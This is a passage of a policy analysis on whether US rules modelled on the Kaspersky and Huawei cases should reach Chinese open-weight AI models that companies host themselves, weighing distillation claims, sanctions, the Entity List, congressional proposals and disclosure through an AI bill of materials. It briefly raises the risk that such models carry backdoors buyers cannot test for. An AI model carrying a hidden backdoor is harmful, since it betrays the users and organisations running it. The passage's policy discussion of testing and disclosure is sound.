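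This complicates Remler's use of the rule, since a self-hosted model is software that its Chinese maker no longer maintains. But the exception only partly supports the argument about self-hosted models, because it has a cut-off date, which Commerce would not have needed if it had cared only about access. Code that a Chinese firm delivers in April 2026 and never touches again is still banned. The date suggests that Commerce mainly wanted to spare carmakers from rewriting millions of lines of existing code, and found this tolerable only if Chinese firms stopped maintaining it. Applied to AI models by analogy, the exception would cover DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, but not Kimi K3, released in July 2026, although neither maker can alter a downloaded copy.

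The other exception covers open-source software whose full human-readable source code is available for anyone to use, study and modify. A file of weights would face the same problem here as under the Czech exemption. A company also loses this exception if it modifies the software for its own products and doesn't share the changes, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's weights when it built Composer 2.

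### The dispute in Washington

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also started an argument about private companies. Uren describes coordinated statements by two senior officials within a week. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, were options. In September, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of the same practice.

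Distillation may be a good reason to punish a company, but it has nothing to do with a vendor's access to its customers' systems. A copy of K3 on a hospital's offline server benefits from any copied American work as much as Moonshot's hosted version does. Self-hosting therefore doesn't address this complaint, and the Kaspersky and Huawei cases, which concerned vendor access, aren't precedents for it. The importance of distillation is also disputed. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a Moonshot competitor, did not think it could explain K3's performance.

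The measures under discussion would affect self-hosted models very differently:

- The Entity List restricts what others may export to a company. It does not stop Americans from downloading the company's files. Z.ai was already on the list, under its Chinese name Zhipu, when Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. A listing mainly makes it harder for the developer to get chips for its next model.
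- Treasury sanctions could block payments to Moonshot, including the fees it wants from American cloud companies for K3. A company using K3 internally pays no fee.
- An executive order could make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma reported in September that the administration was considering one.
- A Commerce Department rule could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese APIs, as Remler proposes.

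Liability for hosting could lead some users to send more data to China. If American hosts withdrew, a small clinic that could not afford its own hardware might pay for an American model, but it might instead send its questions to China through DeepSeek's own API. Remler's version avoids this by covering both hosting and DeepSeek's API.

Khawam says export controls can work only at particular chokepoints once a developer has published the weights. Remler thinks a rush to ban would fail because no prohibition can recall a downloaded model.

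Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter in July warning against broad restrictions on open models. Remler complains that the letter doesn't mention China. Some signatories have an obvious interest in open models; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run them. Some opponents have a financial interest too. Uren cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

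In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' November report went further, and Smalley lists some of its 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. To achieve much of what the committees want, the ban would have to cover self-hosted copies, since companies such as Airbnb already run Chinese models on American servers.

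Two senior House Republicans also urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. By contrast, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to keep open-weight models available because they lower costs across many industries. The restrictions Congress has passed on Chinese models apply to the government's own systems and purchases. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads might not be lawful.

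### Reasons that survive self-hosting

The governments that restricted Kaspersky and Huawei had several concerns, but the third premise rests on only one source of leverage in each precedent. Three of those concerns (jurisdiction, hidden origin and dependence) still apply to some extent when a company runs a Chinese model on its own server.

The argument for judging models by the developer's jurisdiction is that nobody can reliably test them for backdoors, so the developer's government is one of the few useful things a buyer can know in advance. American hosts have not solved this problem. Remler notes that Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and that Microsoft now states in its documentation that such models "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". He also argues that the risk is hard to confine to sensitive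 uses, because code written for a startup may later reach a defence contractor.

The reply is that jurisdiction without access is much less useful to Beijing. A ban based on jurisdiction alone would also have no natural limit, covering a Chinese model that does arithmetic offline as well as an app that collects medical records. Remler himself thinks a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and wants Washington to test first. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular government evaluations.

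A government should have stronger evidence to ban a product for everyone else than to refuse to buy it. Like any customer, a ministry can turn down a supplier on suspicion, and the supplier loses one contract. The Kaspersky measures followed this pattern. In 2017 the United States removed the software from its own computers, but when the Commerce Department restricted private customers in 2024, it set out in detail what the company could do with its access. The third premise is therefore a fair standard for rules on private companies but too strict for a government's own purchases, although the Czech government held itself to something like it.

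A smaller part of the Kaspersky case was the Commerce Department's concern that some customers had Kaspersky's code without knowing it. The problem is worse with downloaded models, because anyone can rename and retrain them. Self-hosting helps the company that downloaded the model, since it knows what it has, but doesn't help that company's customers.

A ban is poorly suited to this problem, however, because a seller who conceals a model's origin can also conceal a banned model. Disclosure fits the problem better. The House committees recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product. A bank could then find out that its coding tool contains a Moonshot model and ask whether anyone has tested it. Remler doubts that these lists would mean much without public test results, and a bank manager would indeed learn almost nothing from the name "Kimi K2.5"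 alone. But the bank can't use test results either unless it knows which model it has.

Dependence is the part of the Huawei precedent that applies best to AI models, and the chairmen rely on it heavily in their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report. They also cite DJI, the Chinese drone maker, whose cheap products had spread through American police departments, farms and utilities before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. The comparison is a good reason to act early but a weaker reason to restrict self-hosted models in particular, since a downloaded copy keeps working during a dispute. A government worried about dependence would do better to start by restricting hosted services and to help fund a competitive American model that companies could download instead.

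Sharma thinks dependence was the real source of Huawei's power, but she draws a modest conclusion for domestic law. She would allow lists of banned suppliers for purchases the government controls, and inspection of both open and closed models. Neither measure would stop the bank in Chicago from running Qwen on its own server.
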